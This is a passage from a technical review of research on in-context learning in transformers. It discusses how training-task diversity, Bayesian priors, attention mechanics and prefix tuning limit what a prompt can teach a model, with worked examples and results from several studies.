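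A model can also fail on functions that were rare in its training data. The cosine waves in Yadlowsky and colleagues' training data had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of a billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately uncommon frequencies but failed as they became extremely rare. These waves all belong to one function class, so training on a class does not guarantee that a model can learn every function in it.

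Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, found a failure on tasks much closer to the training data. Their tasks have the form z = ax + by, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9. The prompt gives values of x, y and z but not a or b, which can normally be worked out from two demonstrations. For example, if x = 132 and y = 5532 give 5796, and x = 355 and y = 22 give 732, then a must be 2 and b must be 1. The researchers replaced all digits with arbitrary symbols so that a model could not rely on arithmetic from pretraining.

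They fine-tuned ByT5, a pretrained language model with 580 million weights, on three sets of these tasks. Every test task had a = 5.

| Tasks in training | Example | Accuracy, 2 demonstrations | Accuracy, 4 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values of a and b | 5x + 3y | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| No task with a = 5 | 3x + 5y | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| No task with a = 5 or b = 5 | 3x + 4y | 0.0% | 6.6% |

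A model trained to multiply y by 5 could often multiply x by 5 when the demonstrations required it. Shinto and colleagues describe this as combining parts of learned tasks. The third model was trained on fewer tasks than the second (81 instead of 90), but that cannot explain the difference, because a model trained on only 56 tasks, some with b = 5, still reached 56.9% with four demonstrations.

Shinto and colleagues call the third condition extrapolation, although the untrained coefficient, 5, lies between coefficients the model had trained on. A method that solved the equations would work for 5 too, so the model seems to have learned something closer to a separate procedure for each coefficient. Every test task was a new member of a known function class, the same kind of novelty that Garg and colleagues' model handled easily. But their model had trained on millions of weight vectors from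 a continuous range, and its answers could be approximately right, whereas Shinto and colleagues counted an answer only if every digit was correct.

The failure was apparently not due to missing information. Shinto and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the task from the activations of ByT5's encoder, the part that processes the prompt. For the third model with four demonstrations, the classifier picked the right pair of coefficients from 100 options 99.3% of the time. They suggest that the model could distinguish the unseen tasks but failed to turn this into correct outputs. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples of all 100 tasks, including those new to the model. Its success shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the model could have used it.

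### From small models to current ones

These experiments show that in-context learning can be excellent within a trained class of functions and fail just outside it, but they are a poor guide to where a large language model would fail. Training only on linear functions does not require a transformer to learn a more general method, whereas pretraining on text includes an enormous variety of tasks, some of them mixed together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* that training on a greater variety of mixed tasks substantially improved performance on unseen ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that function classes and their combinations are hard to define in natural language. They tried to repeat their one-dimensional experiments with a model that handled numbers as tokens, but could not train it successfully.

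The small transformers also had to produce each prediction directly. Current language models can write out intermediate steps, propose a formula, and check it against the demonstrations. This might let them identify a quadratic rule that they would miss if they had to answer at once. The tests on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B don't address this possibility, and both models are much less capable than the systems of late 2026.

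Wang and colleagues acknowledge studies in which large language models learned linear and non-linear functions from examples. They reply that the pretraining data may have included similar tasks, such as tables of statistics. This may be true, but it makes their conclusion hard to test on such models, because if every success can be attributed to similar training data, only failures are informative.

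Another difficulty is that the researcher defines the function class, but the procedure a model learns may be narrower or broader than that class. It was narrower in Shinto and colleagues' experiment. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) describes a broader one, in which a transformer is given points from a distribution and generates more. When the points in the prompt formed a smiling mouth, a shape absent from training, the model placed new points along the same curve. One could describe this as learning a new shape or as applying a familiar procedure for generating points near the given ones.

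## How varied must the training tasks be?

Garg and colleagues drew a new weight vector for every training prompt. Real training data contain a limited number of tasks, many of them similar. Researchers have therefore varied how many tasks a small transformer trains on, and how much those tasks differ, to see when it can learn the rest of the function class.

### The number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer only on a fixed set of M linear regression tasks, each defined by a weight vector drawn from a normal distribution. Each training prompt used one of these vectors, with new inputs and new noise. The vectors had 8 dimensions, the noise had variance 0.25, and a prompt held up to 16 demonstrations. They then tested the transformer on new vectors from the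 same distribution.

They compared the transformer with two reference learners. The first assumes that the test task is one of the M training tasks. Its estimate is an average of the training vectors, in which vector wᵢ has a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

where σ² is the noise variance. At 0.25, a vector whose total squared error on the demonstrations is lower by 1 gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight. No predictor can do better on the training tasks, but this one, the memoriser, can only mix vectors from its list. The second reference learner is ridge regression,

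$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

which is least squares with a pull towards zero. The rows of X are the demonstration inputs, and y holds their outputs. Ridge regression is the best predictor when any vector from the normal distribution can occur.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed the memoriser's, so the transformer did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression and did much better than the memoriser on new tasks, but it fitted the training tasks less well than it could have.

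This change was smooth, but the researchers located a threshold by giving the model more training on the same list. Between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, larger training batches made the model more like the memoriser, as one would expect from extra practice on a fixed list. From 2¹⁵ tasks on, they made it more like ridge regression. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and doubling the number of training steps gave the same result. At that point, the list was still too sparse for the memoriser to do well on new tasks. The transformer even beat a memoriser that replaced each training vector with a small cloud of similar vectors, so it was not just remembering the list imprecisely.

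The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. This growth is slow compared with the number of tasks needed to fill the space densely, which rises exponentially with dimension. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

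### The distance between tasks

Raventós and colleagues spread their training tasks over the whole space, whereas Goddard and colleagues left part of it out. Their tasks were unit vectors in 10 dimensions, and each training vector lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction. The training vectors therefore came from a cap on the unit sphere, which covers the whole sphere at φ = 180°. Each prompt had 50 examples. They trained twelve models, with φ from 15° to 180°, and tested each one on tasks in narrow bands at increasing angles from the fixed direction.

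Without noise, models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and got worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including on the opposite side of the sphere. With a noise variance of 0.25, this change came at about 135°.

In 10 dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, because most of the surface lies close to the equator. In three dimensions the same cap covers 75%, and the change still came at about 120°, so the share of the surface does not determine the threshold. The threshold was also about the same for networks with two, three and ten layers, but it did depend on the kind of task. It was about 135° for a classification task. When the tasks were small neural networks, drawing all the weights as one vector gave a threshold of about 60°, and drawing each layer separately gave about 135°. The function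 class was the same in both cases, so the threshold partly depends on how one measures distance between tasks.

In short prompts, models trained on caps of up to about 90° outperformed least squares. With a 15° cap, for example, predicting with the central vector gives a squared error of at most 0.07 before any demonstrations, while least squares needs ten noiseless demonstrations to determine the rule. In long prompts, the 15° model was worse than least squares even inside its cap. Models trained on wide caps performed much like least squares at every prompt length, although their error never quite reached zero.

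To study number and distance together, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, which covered twelve angles and ten list lengths from 4 to 2,048 tasks, with four runs of each combination. They counted a model as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error. Averaged over the four runs, the results fell into three regimes:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks on the far side |
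|---|---|---|
| Too few | Failure | Failure |
| Enough, but from too narrow a cap | Success | Failure |
| Enough, from a wide cap | Success | Success |

The boundary for success on the far side ran diagonally across the grid, so the angle and number of tasks required depend on each other. A few training tasks spread over a wide cap were not enough even for new tasks inside that cap, presumably because the training tasks were too far apart.

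Some of these models succeeded everywhere with at most 2,048 tasks, far fewer than Raventós and colleagues' threshold. The two numbers measure different things, because Goddard and colleagues asked whether the error was small, while Raventós and colleagues asked whether further training on the same list of tasks would make the model more or less general.

### Why the nearest trained task is a poor answer

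Suppose training covers a 90° cap and the test task lies at 175°. The nearest trained task is then 85° away. If the coordinates of the inputs are independent and have a variance of 1, the expected squared error of an estimate ŵ is its squared distance from the true vector w. For two unit vectors separated by an angle γ, this is

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\gamma$$

At 85° it is about 1.83. Predicting zero for every query gives an error of only 1, because w has length 1. A model that picks the most similar task from its training would therefore do worse here than one that ignores the demonstrations entirely. The same calculation for other caps gives:

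| Training cap | Nearest trained task to a target at 175° | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 130° away | 3.29 |
| 90° | 85° away | 1.83 |
| 120° | 55° away | 0.85 |
| 135° | 40° away | 0.47 |

Goddard and colleagues use this error as a bound on the optimal Bayesian learner for the training distribution. That learner gives no weight to tasks outside the cap. The bound is exact only without noise, when the learner can do no better than choose the nearest task in the cap. With noise, the learner averages several plausible vectors, and the average lies inside the sphere, which can reduce the error somewhat.

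The transformers trained on caps of 45° or more beat the bound at 175°, which was possible only because they were not exact Bayesian learners for their training data. Exact Bayesian learning would have given a lower training error, so in this case optimising the training objective imperfectly helped with unseen tasks. It remains unclear which prior, if any, would reproduce the transformers' behaviour.

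### What exact theory explains

Simplified transformers make it possible to calculate where such thresholds come from. In linear attention, which leaves out most of a transformer's nonlinear parts, the prediction is roughly

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top\, \Gamma \left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i\right)$$

where ℓ is the number of demonstrations. Training only has to find the matrix Γ. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the error of such a model when the number of dimensions d is very large. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the results. The paper measures memorisation by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. With long prompts and plenty of training data, this gap is proportional to 1 − M/d when there are fewer tasks than dimensions,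 and it is zero when there are more.

The threshold is therefore one task per dimension. This would be 8 tasks in the problem Raventós and colleagues studied, but their transformer needed more than 16,000. Much of the difference probably comes from the network. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) points out that a linear model cannot represent the memorising solution exactly, whereas a full transformer can store a long list of vectors. The two thresholds are also defined differently. Lu and colleagues found a similar change near one task per dimension in small nonlinear transformers, and Raventós and colleagues' model began to depart from the memoriser at 64 tasks, well below its own threshold.

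Direction matters in the theory as well as number. Kwon and colleagues, who showed that linear attention can reach any sum of its training directions, also calculated its error outside them. If the training vectors fill q dimensions and the test vectors are tilted out of that space by an angle θ, the error with very long prompts is

$$q\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

Predicting zero would give an error of q + σ². A tilt of 30° loses a quarter of the signal, and at 90° the model learns nothing from the demonstrations. This happens, for example, if only the first five inputs ever affected the output during training. The model then does not use the sixth input, even when it determines the output in the demonstrations. A GPT-2 model followed the same pattern in experiments.

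This result does not explain the 120° threshold, although Kwon and colleagues present it as an explanation for such findings. Weighted sums of the vectors in even a narrow cap can produce every other vector, so a 15° cap would satisfy the theorem's condition. The theorem assumes unlimited prompt lengths in training and testing, but with finite prompts a strong prior can still help.

Adding training tasks can even increase the test error when some directions are much weaker than others in training. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the theory of Lu and colleagues to this case. The error fell as the number of training tasks grew if the test tasks resembled the training tasks, but it could fall and then rise, or rise throughout, if the test tasks lay along a direction that was weak in training.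 This is plausibly because a model trained on more tasks estimates more accurately which directions are weak, and discounts them more. Letey and colleagues also found cases where training on the test distribution itself is not the best choice.

### Does the ability last?

Cagnetta and Christensen question whether a model that has passed a diversity threshold stays general. In their problem, each document comes from one of D topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for K words. A model can predict the next word by memorising the topics and working out which one the document belongs to. Alternatively, it can count the words so far and estimate the probability of word a as

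$$\frac{C_a + 1}{t + K}$$

where C_a is the number of times the word has occurred among the first t words. With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that made up 15 of the first 96 would get a probability of 16/128, or 12.5%. This method works equally well for topics that never occurred in training.

The amount of training data needed to learn the counting method depends on the vocabulary and the document length, but not on the number of topics. Memorising the topics takes at least about D × K words of training text, because there are D × K probabilities to learn. With enough topics, the model therefore learns to count first. Once the training data exceed D × K words, it switches to memorising, and its error on new topics rises. One-layer transformers made this switch at the predicted point. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that models inevitably lose in-context learning as the data grow, unless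 something limits the network or its training.

Raventós and colleagues saw no such loss above their threshold, even after training the smaller model four times as long. Lack of data can hardly be the reason, because a list of 2¹⁵ tasks in 8 dimensions contains about 262,000 numbers, and the standard training run had about two billion outputs to learn them from. A limit on what the network could store, or on what gradient descent could find, is more likely, and would fit their finding that enlarging the smaller model raised its threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), which used Markov chains (random sequences where each symbol depends on the one before), also found that both the number of tasks and the network's capacity to represent them affect whether it memorises. The general effect of diversity is well supported, since *In-Context Learning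 Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a change from memorising to generalising across several toy problems, but it is less certain how long the general solution lasts.

### Including rare and extreme tasks

A developer who wants a model to handle unusual tasks could include a few extreme ones in its training. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* studies this by comparing training distributions with the same variance but different tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, tasks far from the centre are rare but much more common than in a normal one.

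The paper proves that a Bayesian learner's uncertainty about the task, after T observations, has a bound whose main term is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

where π(θ\*) is the training density at the true task θ\*. Take a one-dimensional task ten standard deviations from the centre. The logarithm is about 51 for a normal distribution and about 9.7 for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed choice. By this bound, the learner with the normal prior may need about five times as many observations for the same accuracy.

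Heavier tails are a disadvantage when there are few training tasks. A second theorem bounds the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same distribution, and this bound is looser for heavier tails. A few extreme tasks can dominate a small sample, which then represents the distribution poorly.

Experiments on linear regression with 64 demonstrations agreed with both predictions. With unlimited training tasks, the normal distribution did best on test tasks close to the centre, and the heavy-tailed ones did best on those far away. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage on distant tasks. A separate experiment showed that the number of training tasks needed also depends on the data within each task. When the model had to continue random sequences with a long memory of past values, cutting the number of training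 tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled its error, but the same cut hardly changed its error on sequences with a shorter memory.

### Looking for a threshold in language models

A threshold of 16,384 vectors or 120° applies to one toy problem, and nobody can convert it into an amount or variety of text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) similarly describes this kind of evidence as limited to narrower settings than in-context learning in general. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or count them. A page of restaurant reviews with star ratings might be one task, several, or part of a much broader one. Without a measure of distance between tasks, there is also no equivalent of the angle φ.

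The closest attempts count instructions, which are easier to define. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained models to follow instructions for replacing one piece of text in a string with another. The number of different instructions mattered more than the number of examples of each. *Only-IF* (2024) reports that performance in such an experiment rises sharply with the number of instructions. Models trained on fewer than 300 instructions consistently failed on new ones, however many examples they saw of each, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded. When most of the training examples required no change to the string, about 400 instructions were enough. These tasks are artificial, and every new instruction has the same form as the old ones, so the result resembles the threshold for new members of a known function class.

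Studies with ordinary language tasks have found that performance improves with task diversity, but without a comparable step. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) collected 61 tasks with written instructions and fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, on some of them. BART's performance on the remaining tasks rose consistently with the number of training tasks. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) found a similar improvement as fine-tuning covered more groups of tasks, but only in sufficiently large models.

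Neither study could have located a threshold like the one Raventós and colleagues found, because both started with models already pretrained on large amounts of text and varied only the fine-tuning tasks. "Unseen" in both studies means absent from the fine-tuning data. If pretraining had already taken a model past a threshold, fine-tuning on more tasks could still improve its scores by teaching it to follow instructions.

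## Why would training limit what a prompt can teach?

Many of the small transformers in the previous two sections answered with functions from their training, even after dozens of demonstrations of a different function. The best-known explanation, a Bayesian one, assumes that pretraining fixes a set of possible tasks and a probability for each, so a prompt can only shift probability among them. Another explanation concerns attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer. Both imply that some tasks require a change to the weights, but it is unclear how far either applies to large language models.

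### From a mixture of tasks to a prediction

The Bayesian account starts from the fact that most documents follow one pattern. A short biography on the web, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that a model must work out which pattern a document follows to predict its next words, and can then do the same with a prompt. When the prompt stated that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then began a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability.

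The derivation has three steps. First, suppose that each training document follows one task t, which occurs with probability π(t), and that nothing in the document names the task. The probability of a text s is then a mixture:

$$p(s) = \sum_t \pi(t)\, p(s \mid t)$$

Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards p(s), and the account assumes that they match it exactly.

Second, let D be a prompt, including its query. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of each task after reading the prompt:

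$$p(t \mid D) = \frac{\pi(t)\, p(D \mid t)}{\sum_{t'} \pi(t')\, p(D \mid t')}$$

Third, the probability of an output y is an average over the tasks, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_t p(t \mid D)\, p(y \mid D, t)$$

Any model that matches the training distribution exactly will make this prediction, because the prediction follows from the rules of probability. The model doesn't need to contain a list of tasks or compute any of these terms separately.

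The second step limits what a prompt can teach. If π(t) is zero, the numerator is also zero, so the task's probability stays at zero no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contains. The prediction remains an average over the other tasks.

Real prompts complicate the derivation because they don't look like training documents. A prompt may place "German" just before "Mahatma Gandhi", an order that is rare in biographies. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictor's answers still become the best possible as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, if each demonstration provides more evidence about the task than these odd transitions obscure. The theorem assumes that the prompt's task belongs to the training family.

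They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of an artificial language with five hidden tasks. The networks' accuracy on those tasks rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed in the transformer they tested when the prompts came from five new random tasks.

Another of their results is harder to explain by the training distribution alone. With one vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) had nearly the same loss on held-out pretraining text, 1.33 and 1.35, but the transformer's in-context accuracy was 84.7% and the LSTM's was 95.8%. The account describes a network that fits the training data perfectly, while two imperfect networks can fit the data about equally well and still differ considerably on prompts.

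### A coin outside the training set

The limit is easy to calculate for coin flips. Suppose a model has trained only on sequences from two equally common coins, one with a heads probability of 0.3 and the other with 0.7. It then reads flips from a new coin with a heads probability of 0.9. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin are (7/3) to the power h − t.

| Flips read | Heads | Posterior for the 0.7 coin | Predicted probability of heads |
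|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 0.580 |
| 10 | 9 | 99.9% | 0.700 |
| 100 | 90 | almost 100% | 0.700 |

The prediction cannot rise above 0.7 because it is a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.7. The prompt contains the information needed to do better, since 90 heads in 100 flips are more than 100,000 times as likely from a 0.9 coin as from a 0.7 coin. But the model gives the 0.9 coin no prior probability.

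The cost of predicting 0.7 is the extra log loss per flip, compared with a predictor that knows the coin:

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116 \text{ nats}$$

Predicting with the coin's true probability gives a loss of 0.325 nats per flip (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). This model's loss settles at 0.441, which is 0.116 higher, however many more flips the prompt contains. Predicting 0.3 would add 0.794 nats to the 0.325. The posterior moves to the known coin with the smaller extra loss, much as the transformers trained on several function classes selected the class with the lowest error.

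Accuracy would not show the difference, as with the label probabilities that Kossen and colleagues measured, because a model that predicts a 0.7 probability of heads and one that predicts 0.9 both guess heads every time.

Updating the weights on the same flips that appear in the prompt can remove the extra loss, because it changes what the model can predict. Suppose the weights store the heads probability p as its log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The average gradient of the log loss with respect to z is p − 0.9, which is −0.2 when p is 0.7. One gradient descent step of size 1 therefore raises z by 0.2, which moves p from 0.70 to about 0.74. Further steps move p toward 0.9, where the gradient is zero.

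This reasoning applies to an ideal predictor, but a trained network can behave differently. Some of Goddard and colleagues' transformers did better than the Bayesian bound on tasks far from those in training.

### How much evidence a known task needs

A very small prior is a much weaker obstacle than a prior of zero. The log posterior odds between two tasks equal the log prior odds plus a contribution from each demonstration. If the demonstrations are independent, their total contribution grows roughly in proportion to their number, while the prior term stays fixed.

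In the coin example, each flip of the 0.7 coin adds an average of 0.339 nats of evidence against the 0.3 coin. If the prior odds in favour of the 0.7 coin are one in a million, the two coins become equally likely after about 41 flips, and if the odds are one in a trillion, after about 82.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. Their theorem bounds the number of demonstrations needed, whereas Xie and colleagues' concerns unlimited demonstrations, and it allows for imperfect pretraining. The bound depends logarithmically on the smallest prior probability of any task, and also on how easily the tasks can be told apart. The proof requires every task to have a prior above some positive constant, and Wies and colleagues leave tasks outside the pretraining distribution as an open question.

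Their theorem still holds when the demonstrations have randomly flipped labels, because the inputs alone can identify the task. They therefore describe in-context learning in this setting as identifying a task more than learning it. This would explain why random labels reduced accuracy so little in the experiments of Min and colleagues. But the theorem assumes that tasks differ by more than a single label token can reveal, so it does not cover two tasks with the same inputs and opposite labels.

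How much evidence a prompt provides also depends on which demonstrations the user chooses. Tong and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris. Both pairs fit "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they don't show whether the answer for the United States should be Washington or New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out "name the capital".

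In a test of this idea, two of Alibaba's open-weights Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. The larger model was right 20% of the time when its eight demonstrations fitted several rules, and 60% of the time when they pointed clearly to distinctive national sports. The Bayesian account predicts this difference, but so would almost any theory in which models learn from examples.

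### Choosing one possibility and keeping two

A prompt can also fail when every coin involved could have appeared in training. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small transformers and LSTMs on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence had its own coin, with a heads probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best predictor for these data is the counting method from Cagnetta and Christensen's topic problem, applied to two outcomes instead of a vocabulary. After h heads in n flips, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2).

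They then tried two ways of adapting the networks to new targets. In prefix tuning, they kept the weights fixed and searched for a short sequence to place before the flips. In weight tuning, they changed some or all of the weights by gradient descent. They compared every result with the exact Bayesian predictor for the target.

The first target was a single coin with a heads probability of 0.2. In principle, a long prompt of flips can reach it. After 200 heads in 1,000 flips, the counting rule predicts 0.2006, and one more head hardly changes that. A prompt of six flips is too short. After one head and five tails, the rule predicts 0.25, and another head raises the prediction to 0.33.

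Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 sequences of six flips, and none reached the best possible performance, but a soft prompt of the same length did. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that researchers train by gradient descent and feed to the network in place of tokens. These vectors don't have to match real tokens, so they can put the network into states that no six flips could produce. The other two kinds of trained prefix fell short, while most of the weight-tuning methods did very well.

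The second target was an equal mixture of two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Each test sequence uses one of them throughout. The ideal predictor starts at 0.5, moves to 0.68 after a single head, and is very close to 0.8 after eight heads in ten flips. The untuned counting rule is still at 0.75 after those ten flips, because it also gives weight to coins with every other heads probability.

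No prompt of real flips can turn the counting rule into this predictor. Starting from a uniform prior, h heads and t tails give a posterior density for the heads probability θ that is proportional to

$$\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{t}$$

This curve has at most one peak, but the target needs two, at 0.2 and 0.8. A prompt with mostly tails moves the peak towards 0.2 and makes the 0.8 coin implausible. A long prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails puts the peak at 0.5, which matches neither coin. Each flip narrows the posterior around a single value, but the user needs a prompt that rules out the values between 0.2 and 0.8 while keeping both coins plausible.

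In the experiments, none of the prefix methods reached the best possible performance on the mixture. Soft prompts did better than the untuned network but still fell short, even when the prefix was lengthened from 6 to 25 positions. Tuning all the weights reached that performance in both networks, and LoRA reached it in the transformer, the only network where it was tested.

The failure depends on the training distribution. If a model had trained only on coins that land heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave the two kinds of coin equally likely. Genewein and colleagues consider such cases rare and somewhat artificial.

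The experiment provides limited evidence about everyday prompting. The tuning methods used 256,000 sequences from the target, so the experiment doesn't show that weight tuning works from a handful of examples. The theorem covers prompts made of real tokens, but the failure of soft prompts is only an experimental result, in a transformer with a single attention layer. Soft prompts even made an untrained transformer predict the mixture fairly well for the first 50 flips, which the Bayesian account doesn't explain.

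### What a prefix changes inside a transformer

The Bayesian argument concerns the training data and would apply to any network that fits that data perfectly. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives a separate argument based on how attention works.

An attention head produces its output at each position by averaging vectors computed from the tokens it can see. Token j receives a weight proportional to exp(score), where the score depends on token j and the current token i. The head then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. Adding a prefix vector s adds one term to that total. If the prefix takes a share a of the attention, the weights on the other tokens become

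$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\, A_{ij}$$

so every original weight shrinks by the same factor. For example, if a head gave two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the prefix takes half of the attention, they now get 0.3 and 0.2. The first token still gets one and a half times as much as the second. The output changes from o to

$$o'_i = (1 - a_i)\, o_i + a_i\, W_V s$$

where W_V is one of the head's weight matrices. The prefix pulls the output towards a fixed vector, W_V s. The rest of the prompt affects how strong the pull is but not its direction. Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves, and so can change which tokens the head attends to.

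The result matters for in-context learning because every ordinary prompt has an equivalent prefix, which one can construct by supplying the activations that the demonstrations produce in each layer directly as prefix vectors. Demonstrations placed before the query therefore cannot do anything that is impossible with a prefix.

The second formula implies that a prefix can't teach some tasks to a single layer with one head. Take two prompts of the same length that end in the same token, such as the arrow after a restaurant review. The prefix pulls the output at that last position towards a target that depends only on the prefix and the arrow, so the target is the same in both prompts, although the strength of the pull may differ. Suppose one component of the output is −1 for the first review and 1 for the second, and the new task requires −2 and 2, which doubling W_V would produce. The prefix's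 target would have to be below −1 to lower the first value and above 1 to raise the second. A longer prefix doesn't help, because it still pulls towards a single average.

Petrov and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order, whose attention head attended to the smallest digits first. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order by making the head attend to the largest digits first. Prefix tuning failed to teach the new order, and the head continued to attend to the zeros. They also report that fine-tuning can learn a new task when it trains only as many parameters as a prefix has, so the prefix's small size does not fully explain the failure.

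The limit depends on the weights that pretraining has produced. Petrov and colleagues also construct a transformer by hand in which one soft vector acts as a lookup table that can specify any mapping from an input token to an output token. Their later paper, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), examines whether prompting can modify a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily and, as its title indicates, finds that it sometimes can. The existence of such transformers does not show that pretraining on text produces one.

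The argument about attention is weaker for models with more than one layer. In the first layer, the prefix leaves the relative attention among the other tokens unchanged, which Petrov and colleagues confirmed in LLaMA. But the prefix changes that layer's output, which is the second layer's input. The second layer then computes its attention scores from different vectors, so the relative attention among those tokens can change.

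Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that this does happen in large models. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found clearly different attention patterns in the final layer before and after prefix tuning. In Qwen2.5-3B, they measured how similar the model's internal representations were before and after tuning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity was 0.998 after LoRA, 0.824 after tuning a prefix of 32 vectors, and 0.796 with 64 vectors.

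This evidence is limited. The attention patterns come from one test input from each of two datasets. The similarity scores cannot show that relative attention changed, because the pull towards a fixed vector would alter the representations even if relative attention stayed the same. Still, attention can mathematically change in deeper layers, so the single-layer theorem cannot rule out new attention patterns in a deep model. It is unknown whether a prefix can produce the particular pattern that a new task needs.

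The paper offers another reason why prefix tuning performs poorly in modern models. The prefix and the input share a fixed total of attention, so if either is long, it can leave too little for the other. Removing the prefix from this shared total raised average accuracy by 29.4 percentage points over ordinary prefix tuning in six small-data tests. But the new method also adds a trainable matrix to each attention layer, so part of the gain may come from what are effectively extra weights.

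### Reaching new tasks through known ones

A task with zero prior probability may still consist of steps that the model knows. In their 2024 paper comparing LLaMA-2-70B with logistic regression, Li and colleagues propose composition as a general explanation of in-context learning: the model uses the demonstrations to select a combination of tasks from pretraining. Their text-classification experiments gave this explanation some support. They also produced counterexamples to two alternatives, that the model selects a single known task and that it applies a general learning algorithm.

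In the Bayesian account, demonstrations can select a combined task such as "judge the sentiment, then write the label in Finnish" only if pretraining gave some probability to the combination itself, not just to its parts. The combination is then just another known task. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might form such combinations by separating the meaning of a text from operations such as copying or reordering, and then applying a familiar operation to new material.

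Tong and colleagues avoid this obstacle by running the steps separately. A program calls the model once for each step, with demonstrations of that step only, and passes the result to the next call. The model then has to identify only familiar tasks. In their theorem, the error of a plan with K steps is at most the sum of the errors of the steps:

$$\text{error} \le \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left( \beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k \right)$$

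N is the number of demonstrations, and α_k measures how clearly each demonstration identifies step k. The constant β_k covers other difficulties of the step, such as a low prior. The term ε_k measures how far the real model departs from the ideal one, and more demonstrations may not reduce it. With ten steps and an error of at most 1% in each, the bound for the whole plan is 10%. A single step with an error of 40% would make the plan unreliable.

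The researchers tried this with seven-digit addition in Llama-3.2-3B, after using LoRA to train it on six-digit sums. One plan used only operations they had first trained the model to do: six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by ten and a final step that combined the results. For example, to add 4,583,217 and 2,164,305, the plan adds the first six digits of each number to get 674,751, adds the last digits to get 12, and then computes 674,751 × 10 + 12 = 6,747,522. Another plan included seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably, and it did worse than asking for the answer directly.

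The experiment shows that the choice of steps matters a lot, but the researchers supplied both plans. Liu and colleagues' word-swapping tasks suggest that finding a good plan can be hard.

An unfamiliar instruction is easier to overcome than an unfamiliar task. In Tong and colleagues' analysis, a misleading instruction shifts the odds towards the wrong task by a fixed amount, while every demonstration adds evidence for the right one, so enough demonstrations will outweigh the instruction in the ideal model. If each demonstration has a different misleading instruction, the misleading evidence also grows, and success depends on whether the useful evidence grows faster.

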